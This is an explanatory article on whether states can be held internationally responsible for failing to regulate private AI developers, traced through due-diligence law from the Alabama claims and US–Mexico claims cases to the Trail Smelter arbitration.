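# State responsibility for failing to regulate private AI developers

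## How a state can answer for what a private company does

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken an international obligation and what it then owes. It matters for private companies because a government can break its obligations by doing nothing. If a company's activities endanger people in another country, and the government with power over that company fails to take reasonable care to prevent the harm, the injured country may have a claim against that government. Lawyers use "due diligence" to mean the reasonable care a state must take to prevent or stop harm by actors it can regulate or restrain. States have argued about this duty since the 1870s, first over warships and later over smelter fumes, embassies and greenhouse gases. The newest argument is whether it covers the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

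International law developed as law between states, and most of it still binds only states. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law, or custom, consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. Companies normally neither join treaties nor create custom through their own practice. They must follow the national law of the places where they operate.

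There are exceptions. International criminal law applies to company directors as individuals, firms that mine the deep seabed take on duties under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and European Union regulations bind companies inside the Union directly. None of these creates a general duty for companies to avoid harming people abroad. States that want to change what companies do therefore usually promise one another to regulate, and each then passes domestic laws that bind the companies.

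### Attribution and failure to act

The standard statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission (ILC) is a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments use them widely. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is both attributable to the state and a breach of one of its international obligations.

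Attribution means treating the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of the state. Ministers, soldiers, judges, legislators and provincial inspectors are all organs of the state, and what they do in their official capacity is the state's act. A private company's conduct normally is not, even if the company has its registered office, staff and machinery in the country. Otherwise, each government would be answerable for everything its citizens do, even though people and firms mostly act on their own account.

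A company's conduct can make a state responsible in two ways. The first is attribution, where the company's conduct counts as the state's own because the company was acting for the state, for instance under officials' direction or in exercising public powers they gave it. The second is a failure to act, where the company acted for itself but the state broke a separate duty by failing to prevent, stop or punish what the company did. *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government* (Varga, 2020) describes the state in such cases as responsible for its own failure to prevent or redress the private conduct, not for the conduct itself.

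The International Law Commission (1975) used an embassy to illustrate the difference between acts of the state and private acts. If a policeman wrongly enters an embassy, the entry is an act of the state. If a private intruder does so, the state commits a wrong only by omission, if its officials failed to protect the building or punish the intruder.

When a state is accused of failing to regulate a company, the conduct attributed to it is the inaction of its own organs, such as a legislature that passed no law or a regulator that never inspected. Attribution is therefore seldom hard to establish, and the dispute is usually about whether the state had a duty to act and how much that duty required. The ILC's articles do not settle this, because they contain what lawyers call secondary rules, which deal with the general conditions and consequences of a breach. The duties themselves are primary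 rules, and a claimant has to find one in a treaty or in custom that covers the harm in question.

### A factory on a river

Suppose solvent leaks from a storage tank at a privately owned chemical plant, and a river carries it across the border, where it kills fish and closes a town's water supply for two months. This is transboundary harm, meaning harm in one state from an activity in another. The upstream state is the state of origin, the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place. Whether it is responsible depends on facts beyond the damage itself.

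In one version, the upstream state's ministry of industry ordered the manager to empty the tank into the river. The company acted on the state's instructions, so the poisoning is the state's own act, and the downstream state does not need to ask how well anyone inspected the works.

In a second version of the case, there is no order, and no official wanted the leak or knew it was about to happen. But inspectors had reported a crack in the tank eighteen months earlier, and the ministry had filed the report and done nothing. The leak is still the company's act, but the ministry's inaction is attributed to the state, and it is a breach if the state had a duty to take care to prevent cross-border pollution. The downstream state has more to prove than if there had been an order. It must show that officials knew or should have known of the danger, that they could have acted, and that a reasonably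 careful government would have done so. It may also recover less if the tank would have burst even if the ministry had acted.

In a final version of the example, the law required a double-walled tank and inspectors came every quarter, but the owner forged the test certificates so well that no reasonable inspection would have caught him. The damage is the same, but the upstream state has probably breached no obligation, and the town is left to sue the company. The state could still breach its obligations afterwards if its authorities let the leak continue or refused to investigate the owner.

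In all of these versions, the upstream state could not excuse itself by arguing that its own statutes gave the inspectors no power to close a factory, because a state cannot use its internal law to escape an international obligation. It also could not argue that a province had issued the licence, because provincial authorities are organs of the state too.

A case similar to the cracked-tank example occurred in 1986, when chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. In the dispute with Germany that followed, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

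### Effort and outcome

The forged certificates clear the upstream state of responsibility because its duty is an obligation of conduct. Such an obligation requires a proper effort, and a state can meet it even if the harm occurs. An obligation of result requires the outcome itself. The European Court of Human Rights applied an obligation of result in 1985, when it asked whether Italy had given a man tried without his knowledge the fair hearing that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. In a 1988 case about demonstrations in Austria, it applied an obligation of conduct, holding that a government must take reasonable steps to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully but cannot guarantee that they will. The distinction is not always clear, since even in the Italian case the judges considered what more Italy could have done.

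An obligation of conduct is still binding. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to legal advisers of the Council of Europe's member states, Ridings (2025), who leads the ILC's current study of the subject, described acting with due diligence as deploying adequate means, making the best possible efforts and doing "the utmost" to obtain the result. She added that the standard varies with the risk of harm, the urgency, the state of technology and the means available to the particular state. A poor country with four inspectors therefore does not have to do the same things as a rich one with four thousand. This flexibility is also the duty's main weakness, since a government that has done little can usually argue that little was reasonable.

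Under the ILC's articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event only when the event occurs. A government that never inspects a storage tank does not breach that obligation unless the tank fails, though it may breach others, such as a duty to assess the risk or to warn a neighbouring state. The AI harms that worry people most have not happened, and a claim for failing to prevent them could be brought only after they did. Duties to assess and supervise dangerous activities apply earlier, so they look more useful, if they cover AI at all.

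A state can breach only an obligation that bound it at the time of its conduct, so a future AI treaty would not normally cover what governments failed to do in 2026. States have made few treaties about AI so far, so the case for an existing duty to supervise AI developers relies heavily on customary international law and on older treaties written for other dangers.

### Courts, arbitrators and consent

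A state becomes responsible to the injured state when it breaches an obligation, even if no court ever hears the case. But an international court can decide a claim against a state only if that state has consented. A state can consent in a treaty or in a general declaration that accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court. It can also agree to go to court after a dispute has begun. The United States ended its general declaration in the 1980s, and China has none. To bring either country before the ICJ over an AI company, a government would therefore need a treaty clause that gave the Court jurisdiction, or the defendant's agreement.

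Arbitration between states is older than judgment by a standing court. The two states choose arbitrators, agree on the question and promise to accept the award. A standing court's judgment binds only the parties to the case. Later courts and governments cite both awards and judgments, so a dispute between two states can shape the law for others.

For an advisory opinion, by contrast, a body such as the UN General Assembly puts a legal question to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). There is no defendant, and the Court can answer without any state's consent to be sued. On 29 March 2023 the General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change, using a procedure based on Article 65(1) of the Court's Statute, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Court answered on 23 July 2025 in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025).

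Advisory opinions do not bind states, but Slaughter and May, another law firm, regards them as highly persuasive and expects this one to carry particular weight because all fifteen judges supported it. In a passage that Ridings quotes, the Court said that a state may be responsible for not taking "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. This is the failure-to-act route, though the Court was discussing greenhouse gases.

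Under human rights law, individual victims can also bring claims, unlike in the factory case. The state's duty to protect people from private actors is called a positive obligation, as distinct from its duty not to harm them. The UN Human Rights Committee, in a passage that the Carter Center reproduces, says a state may itself commit a violation if it fails to "prevent, punish, investigate or redress" harm by private persons or entities.

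### The question for AI

The developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, or frontier AI developers, are mostly private companies in a few states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese. Their services reach people almost everywhere. A developer's home government has a great deal of power over how it trains and tests its models. The government of Kenya or Peru has very little, though it can regulate how people use a chatbot within its borders.

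The conduct of private AI developers will rarely be attributable to a state, since these companies mostly act for their customers and shareholders. A state might, however, be responsible for its own failure to act. One question is whether the duty of due diligence already requires the developers' home states to take care in overseeing them to protect people abroad. Another is whether states could build on that duty with an agreement that imposes AI safety obligations on developers through national law, without binding companies directly under international law.

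AI cases can be more complicated than the river example. A company may train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell access to a customer in a third, who uses it to harm somebody in a fourth. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives two practical conditions for the duty: the state has power over the source of the risk, and it is aware of the risk or anticipates it. The paper is about cyber operations, but a claim about AI would have to meet the same conditions and some others. A claimant would have to answer five questions.

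1. Which state? The developer's home state is the obvious candidate, but the states that host the data centres or the customer may also have power over part of the activity, and more than one state can be responsible for the same harm.

2. What knowledge? A government may have had a specific warning, or only reason to suspect. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, told his fellow members of the ILC that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know. With AI, much of the relevant knowledge sits in the developers' own test results, which a government may never have asked to see.

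3. What means? A state can act only through the powers and influence it has, such as licences, inspections, courts and export controls. It may also have to acquire powers that it lacks, as the upstream state had to in the case of the factory.

4. How much care? The greater the danger, the more a state must do, but no court has said what that means for a frontier model, and lawyers still dispute whether due diligence is a duty in its own right or a measure of care attached to other duties.

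5. What remedy? A responsible state must end a continuing breach and make reparation for the injury. If it refuses, the injured state may in some circumstances take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the wrongdoer comply. How much pressure a small country could put on the home state of a frontier developer in this way is another matter.

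## The Alabama claims, 1861 to 1872

The first major dispute over a government's failure to restrain private companies arose from the American Civil War. British firms built ships that the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, used to capture and burn American merchant vessels. The British government had not ordered the ships and had declared itself neutral, but the United States demanded compensation from it for letting the ships leave. In 1872 five arbitrators in Geneva awarded the United States 15.5 million dollars in gold. Lawyers have cited the award ever since to argue that a state must take more care when its failure would expose others to more danger, and that it cannot excuse a lack of care by pointing to the weakness of its own laws.

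### The ships and the warnings

Britain proclaimed its neutrality on 13 May 1861. A neutral state stays out of a war and gives neither side military help, but the law of the time let its merchants sell arms to either side at their own risk. The Confederacy depended on such merchants. Evarts (1872), representing the United States in *Argument of Mr. Evarts*, told the arbitrators that the Confederates had no shipyards or foundries and could bring only their money and their intentions to a war at sea. He exaggerated, since they built some warships at home, but they got their most destructive raiders from Britain.

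Britain's Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 made it a crime to equip or arm a ship in Britain, without a royal licence, for war against a friendly state. James Bulloch, the Confederate navy's agent, got round it by having a British yard build a fast ship that left port unarmed. The guns travelled in another vessel, and the crews armed the ship outside British waters.

One of Bullock's first ships was the Oreto, which a Liverpool yard built in 1861 and 1862. According to Balch's *The Alabama Arbitration* (1900), the cover story was that she was for the Italian government, but the Italian consul in Liverpool said he knew nothing about her. On 18 February 1862 Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, told the foreign secretary, Earl Russell, that she was for the Confederates. She sailed anyway, and a court at Nassau, in the British colony of the Bahamas, heard a case against her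 and released her. She then took on guns at a nearby island with the help of a British vessel and became the cruiser Florida.

The Laird yard at Birkenhead, across the river from Liverpool, was meanwhile building a ship known by its yard number, 290. Adams wrote to Russell about it on 23 June 1862. Customs officers could see that it was a warship but reported that they lacked evidence of who would use it. In July the American consul in Liverpool supplied sworn statements, and a leading barrister, Robert Collier, advised that customs should detain it. The papers went to the Queen's Advocate, one of the government's three chief legal advisers, but he was seriously ill and they lay at his house for several days. His two colleagues advised detention on 29 July, but the ship had left Liverpool that morning, supposedly on a trial trip.

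The ship went to Terceira, a Portuguese island in the Azores, where two ships from Britain, the Agrippina and the Bahama, brought her guns, stores and officers. There she raised the Confederate flag and took the name Alabama. She captured and destroyed seventy American vessels, according to an editor's introduction to *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims* (1872), though other counts are nearer sixty. An American warship sank her off Cherbourg in June 1864.

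### Rules that Britain accepted after the event

In the Treaty of Washington of 8 May 1871, the two governments agreed to arbitrate. The United States appointed Adams, whose warnings to Russell were part of the evidence, and Britain appointed its Lord Chief Justice, Sir Alexander Cockburn. Italy appointed Count Sclopis, who presided; Switzerland appointed Jakob Stämpfli; and Brazil appointed the Viscount of Itajubá.

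The negotiators had argued about what law the arbitrators should apply. Cockburn (1872), in *Sir Alexander Cockburn's dissenting opinion in the Alabama Claims Arbitration*, recounts that the British side offered to leave both the law and the facts to the tribunal. The Americans refused to arbitrate unless the two governments first agreed on the principles and applied them to what had already happened. Britain gave way, and Article VI of the treaty contained three rules. A neutral government must:

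1. use due diligence to prevent anyone from fitting out, arming or equipping a ship in its jurisdiction when it has reasonable ground to believe that the ship will make war on a state with which it is at peace, and use the same diligence to stop such a ship from leaving if anyone has adapted it there, even in part, for war;
2. not let either side use its ports or waters as a base for naval operations, to renew or increase its military supplies, or to recruit men;
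3. use due diligence in its ports and waters, and over everyone in its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of these duties.

In the same article, Britain let the arbitrators assume that it had undertaken to act on the rules, but it did not accept that they had been international law when the ships sailed. Its main objection was to the first rule. Cockburn thought general international law allowed a private firm to sell a warship to a country at war as ordinary commerce, and the US Supreme Court had taken much the same view in 1822. Cockburn called Britain's position anomalous, because it had to answer for past conduct under law that the treaty itself had created, and he described its consent as "a great and generous concession".

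British counsel tried to benefit from the reservation. In *Argument of Her Britannic Majesty's Counsel*, which The London Gazette printed in October 1872, they considered a ship built in the course of trade and unable to attack or defend itself when it left. They argued that any duty to stop it had to come from a known rule of international law or from Britain's own undertaking, and that the three rules mattered only because Britain had agreed to them. On their reading, Britain had undertaken only to apply its own statute as it had always interpreted it.

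Evarts replied that this would undermine the bargain. The United States had accepted the three rules as limits on its own conduct in future wars, and in return Britain had let the tribunal apply them to the past. The Americans would hardly have agreed to be fully bound from 1871 if the rules applied only loosely to Britain's conduct in 1862. Even Cockburn, who thought the rules were bad history, accepted this argument and agreed that the tribunal had to treat them as if they had been binding during the war.

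The arbitrators could judge earlier conduct by later rules only because the two parties had told them to, so the award is weak evidence of what customary international law required in 1862.

### Two standards of care

The treaty did not define due diligence. The American lawyers argued for a diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". They expected more of a powerful neutral than of a weak one, and more when carelessness could cause greater injury. They wanted a neutral to look actively for people planning to break its neutrality, deter them, and use every means in its power to stop a plan once it learned of one. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, and one fast cruiser could destroy dozens of merchant ships, so Britain's duty would have been demanding on either measure.

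Britain's standard was the care that governments ordinarily take. Cockburn wrote that, until then, states had not usually held a neutral responsible if it acted in good faith and made fair use of the means it had, and that no country had insisted on this limit more strongly than the United States. He dismissed the American formula as rhetoric that assumed what it had to prove. He also objected to leaving the standard to each arbitrator's sense of the facts. Sclopis, he complained, relied too much on a maxim that the law arises from the facts, and Stämpfli hardly believed in settled international law.

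Cockburn looked for a standard in private law instead. Earlier jurists had divided negligence into three degrees, but the French and Austrian codes, the newer German scholars and recent English judgments had all moved towards a single test of what a person of ordinary prudence would have done in the circumstances. Cockburn applied the same idea to states. He argued that a government should stop an expedition that sets out openly, but that a reasonably watchful government is not to blame for men who slip away in secret to enlist.

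The two standards are closer than the lawyers suggested. Cockburn conceded that his test depended on the circumstances of each case, and a prudent person already takes more care with gunpowder than with coal. They differ in their starting point. If most governments in 1862 would have treated an unarmed hull as ordinary business, Britain might have met a standard of ordinary care, but it would have had more trouble meeting one based on the harm the ship was going to do to American shipping.

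### The award, ship by ship

The tribunal gave its decision on 14 September 1872. It dealt with each ship separately, as the treaty required.

| Ship | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Britain failed in its duties under rules 1 and 3 | 5 to 0, Cockburn for separate reasons |
| Florida | Britain failed under all three rules | 4 to 1 |
| Shenandoah, before Melbourne | No failure | 5 to 0 |
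| Shenandoah, from its arrival at Melbourne | Britain failed under rules 2 and 3 | 3 to 2 |
| Tuscaloosa, Clarence, Tacony and Archer (auxiliary vessels) | Same result as the cruiser each one served | 5 to 0 |
| Retribution | No failure | 3 to 2 |
| Georgia, Sumter, Nashville, Tallahassee and Chickamauga | No failure | 5 to 0 |
| Sallie, Jefferson Davis, Music, Boston and V. H. Joy | No decision, for want of evidence | 5 to 0 |

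The arbitrators relied on the sequence of warnings about the Alabama. American diplomats had complained while the yard was still building the ship, but British officials took no effective step in time, and their order to detain her came too late to carry out. The pursuit that followed achieved nothing. British colonies then let the ship into their ports several times when they should have seized her. Britain could not rely on her later commission as a Confederate warship, because it did not undo the original violation.

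The Shenandoah shows the limits of the duty. She left London as a merchant ship called the Sea King and became a cruiser near Madeira, and all five arbitrators agreed that Britain had done nothing wrong up to that point. Early in 1865 she called at Melbourne, in the British colony of Victoria, where she secretly took on extra men. Three arbitrators found the port authorities negligent and held Britain responsible for everything the ship did after leaving on 18 February 1865, including her attacks on the American whaling fleet in the north Pacific. Itajubá and Cockburn voted against this finding, which imposed a heavy liability for careless policing of a harbour.

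The arbitrators never decided the largest American demand on its merits. Besides compensation for ships and cargoes, the United States had sought compensation for indirect losses, such as higher insurance costs, the transfer of American merchant ships to foreign flags and the expense of a longer war. Senator Charles Sumner had spoken of 2 billion dollars. In May 1872 the British government replied, in a letter printed in The London Gazette, that the treaty tied liability to the acts of each cruiser and did not cover such losses. The dispute nearly ended the arbitration. In June the arbitrators announced that they would exclude the indirect claims under general principles of international law, and the Americans stopped pressing them.

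The final award also limited the damages. By three votes to two, the arbitrators refused to award the cost of chasing the cruisers because they could not separate it from the general cost of the war. They unanimously rejected claims for the ships' expected future earnings as too uncertain. They removed duplicate claims, allowed interest and, by four votes to one, set a single sum of $15.5 million, without dividing it between the ships. Britain paid in September 1873.

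### Care in exact proportion to risk

The majority adopted a standard of care close to the American one. The official text in The London Gazette requires neutral governments to exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a failure would create for either side in the war. The arbitrators added that the circumstances had called for "all possible solicitude" from Britain. They gave almost no reasons for choosing this standard over Cockburn's, and the award does not address his argument from the codes and the English cases.

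The arbitrators' formula measures the care a neutral owes by the danger to the state that would suffer. It leaves out what other neutrals usually did and how strong the neutral was, although the Americans had wanted strength to count. The arbitrators used the word "exact", but they gave no scale for converting an amount of danger into a number of inspectors or a deadline for an order.

The arbitrators did not, however, hold Britain responsible for every ship that threatened American shipping. They found it not responsible for the Georgia or the Sumter. Under the first rule, the duty began only when a government had "reasonable ground to believe" that a ship was meant for war. Britain had specific and repeated warnings about the Alabama and the Florida, but the arbitrators found no breach of that duty when the Sea King left London. The better reading of the award is that the risk determines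 how much a government must do once it has reason to act, so a grave danger that no official had reason to suspect would not create a duty.

Cockburn applied the more lenient test of ordinary prudence and still found Britain at fault over the Alabama, because of the days lost in July 1862. The choice of test could have made a difference for the Florida and for the Shenandoah at Melbourne, where he disagreed with the majority.

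The Spectator, a London weekly, attacked another part of Cockburn's reasoning on 28 September 1872. He had argued that British officials knew of no international duty to stop such ships, so nobody could expect them to act as energetically as they would have under an acknowledged rule. The magazine compared this to St Paul's leniency towards Gentiles who had never received the law. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Cockburn's own statement that the tribunal should treat the rules as if they had been binding at the time. The officials also had guidance from domestic law, since he remarked that the first rule used the same terms as the Foreign Enlistment Act, which they already had a duty to enforce.

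### The plea of insufficient domestic law

The arbitrators' other lasting holding, in the passage on the Alabama, was that Britain could not justify a failure of due diligence by pleading "insufficiency of the legal means of action which it possessed". This is an early statement of the principle under which the upstream state lost in the factory example, although its inspectors had no power to close the plant.

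The holding that inadequate domestic law is no defence has broader support than the holding on risk, because Cockburn agreed with it. He thought it obvious, since a neutral's duties come from international law and would be the same if it had no statute at all. He also wrote that a country whose statute goes further than international law requires does not usually owe other states the additional duties, though lawyers quote this point less often.

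The lawyers had disputed the facts behind the plea. The Americans called the British Act merely penal, because it punished offenders afterwards, while their own legislation let officials step in before a ship left. British counsel answered, in pages that The London Gazette reproduced, that in 1863 the American side had described the two countries' laws as "exactly similar". They also quoted Adams's wartime letters. Russell had called the British law insufficient, and Adams had replied in September 1863, in a letter printed in The London Gazette, that his whole argument relied on the law being sufficient. If it was, Britain had less excuse for not using it, and the Americans had less ground for complaining that Parliament had failed to improve it.

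American counsel also argued that the British executive could act inside its own jurisdiction whatever the Act provided, and had chosen not to. Events in 1863 support this argument. With the 1819 Act still unamended, the government detained two ironclad warships at the Laird yard. Bullock had ordered the ships through a French intermediary, and the navy bought them after they were detained.

The arbitrators were therefore not judging a truly powerless government. Their wording went further than the facts required, and they did not explain how quickly a government must obtain powers it finds it lacks. That gap matters for countries with little legislation on frontier AI. The arbitrators also extended the principle from statutes to court decisions, holding that the Nassau judge's release of the Oreto could not relieve Britain of its responsibility under international law.

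### The 1870 Act and the Hague wording

Parliament passed a new Foreign Enlistment Act in August 1870, before the arbitration began and soon after France and Prussia went to war. The old Act had punished people who equipped or armed a ship, so builders could claim that it did not cover a bare hull. The new Act made it an offence to build a ship, or agree to build one, knowing or having reasonable cause to believe that a foreign state would use it in a war against a friendly country. It also let a minister order the detention of a suspected ship on reasonable and probable cause, without the proof a criminal court would require. Those powers would have dealt with the difficulty that customs officers reported in July 1862.

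In the Treaty of Washington, the two governments promised to invite other maritime powers to accept the three rules, but they could not agree on how to present them and never sent the invitation. Meanwhile, the phrase "due diligence" had become known for its obscurity. *Responsibility of states for damage caused in their territory*, a treatise on injuries to foreigners, describes the Alabama pleadings as the greatest effort lawyers had made in any international case to settle the scope of due diligence.

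In 1907 the states at the Second Hague Peace Conference adopted a convention on neutrality in naval war. Its Article 8 repeats most of the first Washington rule, so a duty that Britain had denied in 1871 became part of a general treaty. But the drafters dropped the due diligence standard and required a neutral government to use "the means at its disposal" to stop the fitting out or arming of such a ship. They used similar words for a neutral's duty to watch its ports and waters.

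The 1907 Hague wording favours neutral states because it measures a neutral's duty by the means it has available, whereas the Geneva arbitrators had measured it by the danger to the country at war. A neutral with two patrol boats therefore has a lighter duty than one with fifty, even if the cruiser in its harbour is equally dangerous. The treatise discusses a dispute over the protection of foreigners in which a state had promised to use the means at its disposal and was not responsible when those means proved ineffective. The Hague drafters left open whether a government's means include laws that it could pass but has not, a question the Geneva tribunal had answered against Britain.

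## Injured foreigners and smelter fumes, 1872 to 1941

The Washington rules of 1871 and the Hague convention of 1907 dealt with the duties of neutral states in wartime. Between the two world wars, arbitrators held governments to a similar duty in peacetime, in cases about murders, riots and eventually air pollution. Most of these disputes began when someone was hurt in a foreign country. The victim's government could bring the claim as its own, a practice called diplomatic protection. The United States and Mexico set up a General Claims Commission in 1923 to hear many such claims, and several of them concerned private killers whom the Mexican police had not caught.

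### The murder of Byron Janes

On 10 July 1918 a dismissed worker named Pedro Carbajal shot Byron Everett Janes, an American mine superintendent, in front of witnesses at El Tigre in the Mexican state of Sonora. The local police chief heard about the shooting within minutes, but he took half an hour to gather his men and insisted that they have horses. They set out about an hour after it happened and did not find Carbajal. He reportedly stayed at a ranch a few miles away for a week and came back to town for alcohol, but the authorities never caught him.

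In the General Claims Commission's *United States on behalf of Laura M. B. Janes et al* (1927), decided on 16 November 1926, the United States claimed $25,000 for the widow and children of a man Carbajal had killed. Carbajal had acted for himself, so the killing was not Mexico's act. Earlier tribunals had often avoided this difficulty by treating a government that let a killer go free as having condoned the crime. On that theory, the state shared responsibility for the killing and owed the family what the killer owed, including the income they had lost.

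The commissioners rejected the theory, holding Carbajal liable for murder and Mexico liable for failing to pursue and punish him. The law-report headnote to the General Claims Commission's *Laura M. B. Janes Case* (1929) also bases the state's responsibility on its failure to apprehend the criminal.

This changed the measure of damages. The commissioners awarded $12,000 for the harm done by the failure itself, mainly the family's grief and indignity at seeing the killer go unpunished and their loss of trust and safety. They did not count Janes's lost earnings, because he was already dead when the police chief failed to act and better policing afterwards would not have restored those earnings. They accepted that the older reasoning might have some basis where a government knew of a planned crime and could have stopped it. This matters for duties of prevention, because the victim's death may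 then be a consequence of the state's failure.

A family's indignity is hard to value in money, and the commissioners did not show how they reached their figure. The law report's other headnote, on the General Claims Commission's measure of damages, lists punitive damages among its subjects, and the sum does look partly like a penalty. The Commission still used the method in a later case, that of George Adams Kennedy, an American whom a Mexican named Manuel Robles wounded in the leg in 1919. Robles received a sentence of two months. The Commission found no failure to protect Kennedy, but it held that the punishment was inadequate and set the damages partly by the Janes rule.

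### How much policing was enough

A month before the Janes decision, the commissioners rejected the claim in *L. F. H. Neer and Pauline Neer (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926), which also concerned an American whose killers went unpunished. They would hold Mexico responsible only if its conduct amounted to an outrage, or fell so far short of international standards that every reasonable person would recognize it as inadequate. A government could therefore investigate a murder quite badly without breaching its duty. This test was much easier to meet than the Geneva arbitrators' standard, which required care in proportion to risk.

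The commissioners also considered what officials knew and whether they had forces within reach. In *J. J. Boyd (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1928), the General Claims Commission found no failure to protect the victim, who died in thinly populated country fifty miles from the nearest Mexican forces. Apart from a murder the day before, there had been only minor crimes in the area.

The General Claims Commission reached the opposite result for an American consular officer who had asked for protection before he was attacked. Only the municipal president replied, and he merely told the local police chief to be vigilant. A masked man entered the officer's house before dawn and shot him through the chest. The Commission treated prevention and punishment as separate duties. It held that Mexico had failed to protect the officer, since international law gives consular officers special protection,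 but it found no failure to punish because the authorities had promptly begun an investigation.

A week after the Janes decision, the commissioners decided a case of direct responsibility, *Thomas H. Youmans (U.S.A.) v. United Mexican States* (1926). A mob had attacked a group of Americans, and Mexican soldiers under an officer's command opened fire on the Americans instead of protecting them. Because the soldiers' acts counted as Mexico's own, the United States did not have to rely only on Mexico's failure to control private people.

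### Huber on the duties of territorial control

In two arbitrations, Max Huber, a Swiss judge at the Permanent Court of International Justice (the ICJ's predecessor), gave the most influential explanation of why a government owes this protection.

In the Spanish Zone of Morocco claims, Britain sought compensation from Spain for losses that British subjects and people under British protection had suffered in northern Morocco, some caused by riots and banditry. Max Huber, who decided the claims, wrote in 1925 that responsibility is the necessary corollary of a right. Spain exercised public authority in the zone, and Britain could not send its own police there, so Spain had to answer for how it kept order. Spain ran the zone as a protectorate and was not its sovereign, which suggests that actual control mattered more than legal title.

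Huber held that Spain could be responsible only for its authorities' failure to take proper care to prevent the bandits' acts or pursue the bandits, not for the acts themselves. As the standard of care, he borrowed the Roman law phrase *diligentia quam in suis*, the care that people take over their own affairs. A government had to use the means it had and look after foreigners' interests as it looked after its own. Like the Hague wording of 1907, this standard allows for a state's weakness.

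Three years later Huber decided the Island of Palmas case, in which the United States and the Netherlands both claimed a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States based its claim on Spain's discovery of the island. Huber awarded it to the Netherlands, which had exercised authority there peacefully for a long time. He reasoned that sovereignty gives a state the exclusive right to act as a state in its territory, and that with this right comes a duty to protect the rights of other states there, including the rights they claim for their nationals. A state that had discovered an island and then stayed away could not perform that duty.

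The passage is part of an argument about title and did not decide a claim for neglect, since nobody had accused the Netherlands of failing to protect anyone. Huber also wrote about protecting other states' rights within the territory, and did not consider a danger that begins there and injures people across the border, which was the problem at Trail.

### The smelter at Trail

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada ran one of the largest smelters in North America at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border with Washington State. The plant smelted zinc and lead and released sulphur dioxide. The company built two 409-foot stacks, in 1925 and 1927, and increased production. By 1930 the plant was emitting nearly 10,000 tons of sulphur a month, about twice as much as in 1916, and gas drifting down the Columbia River valley was damaging American crops and trees.

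Farmers first tried to settle with the company, according to the arbitral decisions in *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952), from Trans-Lex, a legal database at the University of Cologne. J. H. Stroh, whose farm was a few miles south of the boundary, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that its fumes had done damage and paid several farmers. In August 1928 local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its directors' consent, and the payments stopped.

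By then the two governments had referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian body whose reports on such questions did not bind them. In February 1931 the commission unanimously recommended $350,000 in compensation for all damage up to 1 January 1932, and further equipment to remove sulphur from the smoke. Emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, partly because of new acid plants and partly because of the Depression. They rose again as business recovered, and in February 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing.

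In a convention of 15 April 1935, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and the two governments referred the dispute over later damage to three arbitrators: Charles Warren for the United States, Robert Greenshields for Canada, and Jan Hostie, a Belgian, as chairman. The arbitrators had to decide whether the smelter had caused damage since the start of 1932 and, if so, what indemnity was due. They also had to decide whether the smelter should be required to stop causing damage, what operating rules it should follow, and what compensation was due as a result of those decisions.

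### The money and the rule

The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. On 16 April 1938 the tribunal awarded it $78,000 for damage up to 1 October 1937, with $62,000 for farmland and other open land and $16,000 for timberland. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts the payment at $78,179.51, and the extra $179.51 matches two weeks' interest at the tribunal's rate of six per cent. In 1950 the United States returned $8,828.19 of unused compensation to Canada.

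The arbitrators had trouble establishing causation. American experts mostly blamed the gas for the state of the forests, while Canadian experts blamed insects, drought, fires and bad logging. The arbitrators relied heavily on automatic instruments that had recorded sulphur dioxide in the valley since 1931. Once they had found an injury, they accepted a reasonable estimate of its cost. They refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because that loss was too indirect. They also rejected the American government's claim for the cost of its investigations.

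In its final decision of 11 March 1941, the tribunal found that the United States had proved no new damage since October 1937. It then considered whether the smelter should have to avoid future damage, and stated the rule for which lawyers cite the case. Under that rule, no state has the right "to use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory, or to people or property there, if the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

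The two conditions, that the harm be serious and that the claimant prove it clearly, came from the US Supreme Court, which had set them in disputes over sewage when one American state asked it to restrain another. In those cases Missouri had failed to stop pollution from Illinois, and New York had failed to stop a plan by New Jersey. The Trail arbitrators thought their own power over a state's conduct called for the same caution.

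The order for the smelter was stricter than the general rule. As long as conditions in the valley stayed the same, the plant had to avoid any fume damage that American courts would compensate in a suit between private individuals. A farmer's loss could therefore count even if it was too small to support a claim between states.

### Rules for running the plant

The arbitrators had been unwilling to set permanent operating rules in 1938 because they did not yet understand how the gas travelled. They ordered nearly three years of experiments at Canada's expense, under the scientists Reginald Dean and Robert Swain. The team used balloons, aircraft and new instruments, and wrote a 374-page report.

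According to the Trans-Lex text, gas often collected high above the valley overnight during the growing season. When the morning sun heated the ground and disturbed the air, the gas came down at almost the same time in places many miles apart. An instrument near the border could give little warning, so the smelter had to cut its emissions before sunrise. In winter the smoke usually took several hours to drift down the valley, so a reading near the plant could give the operators time to react.

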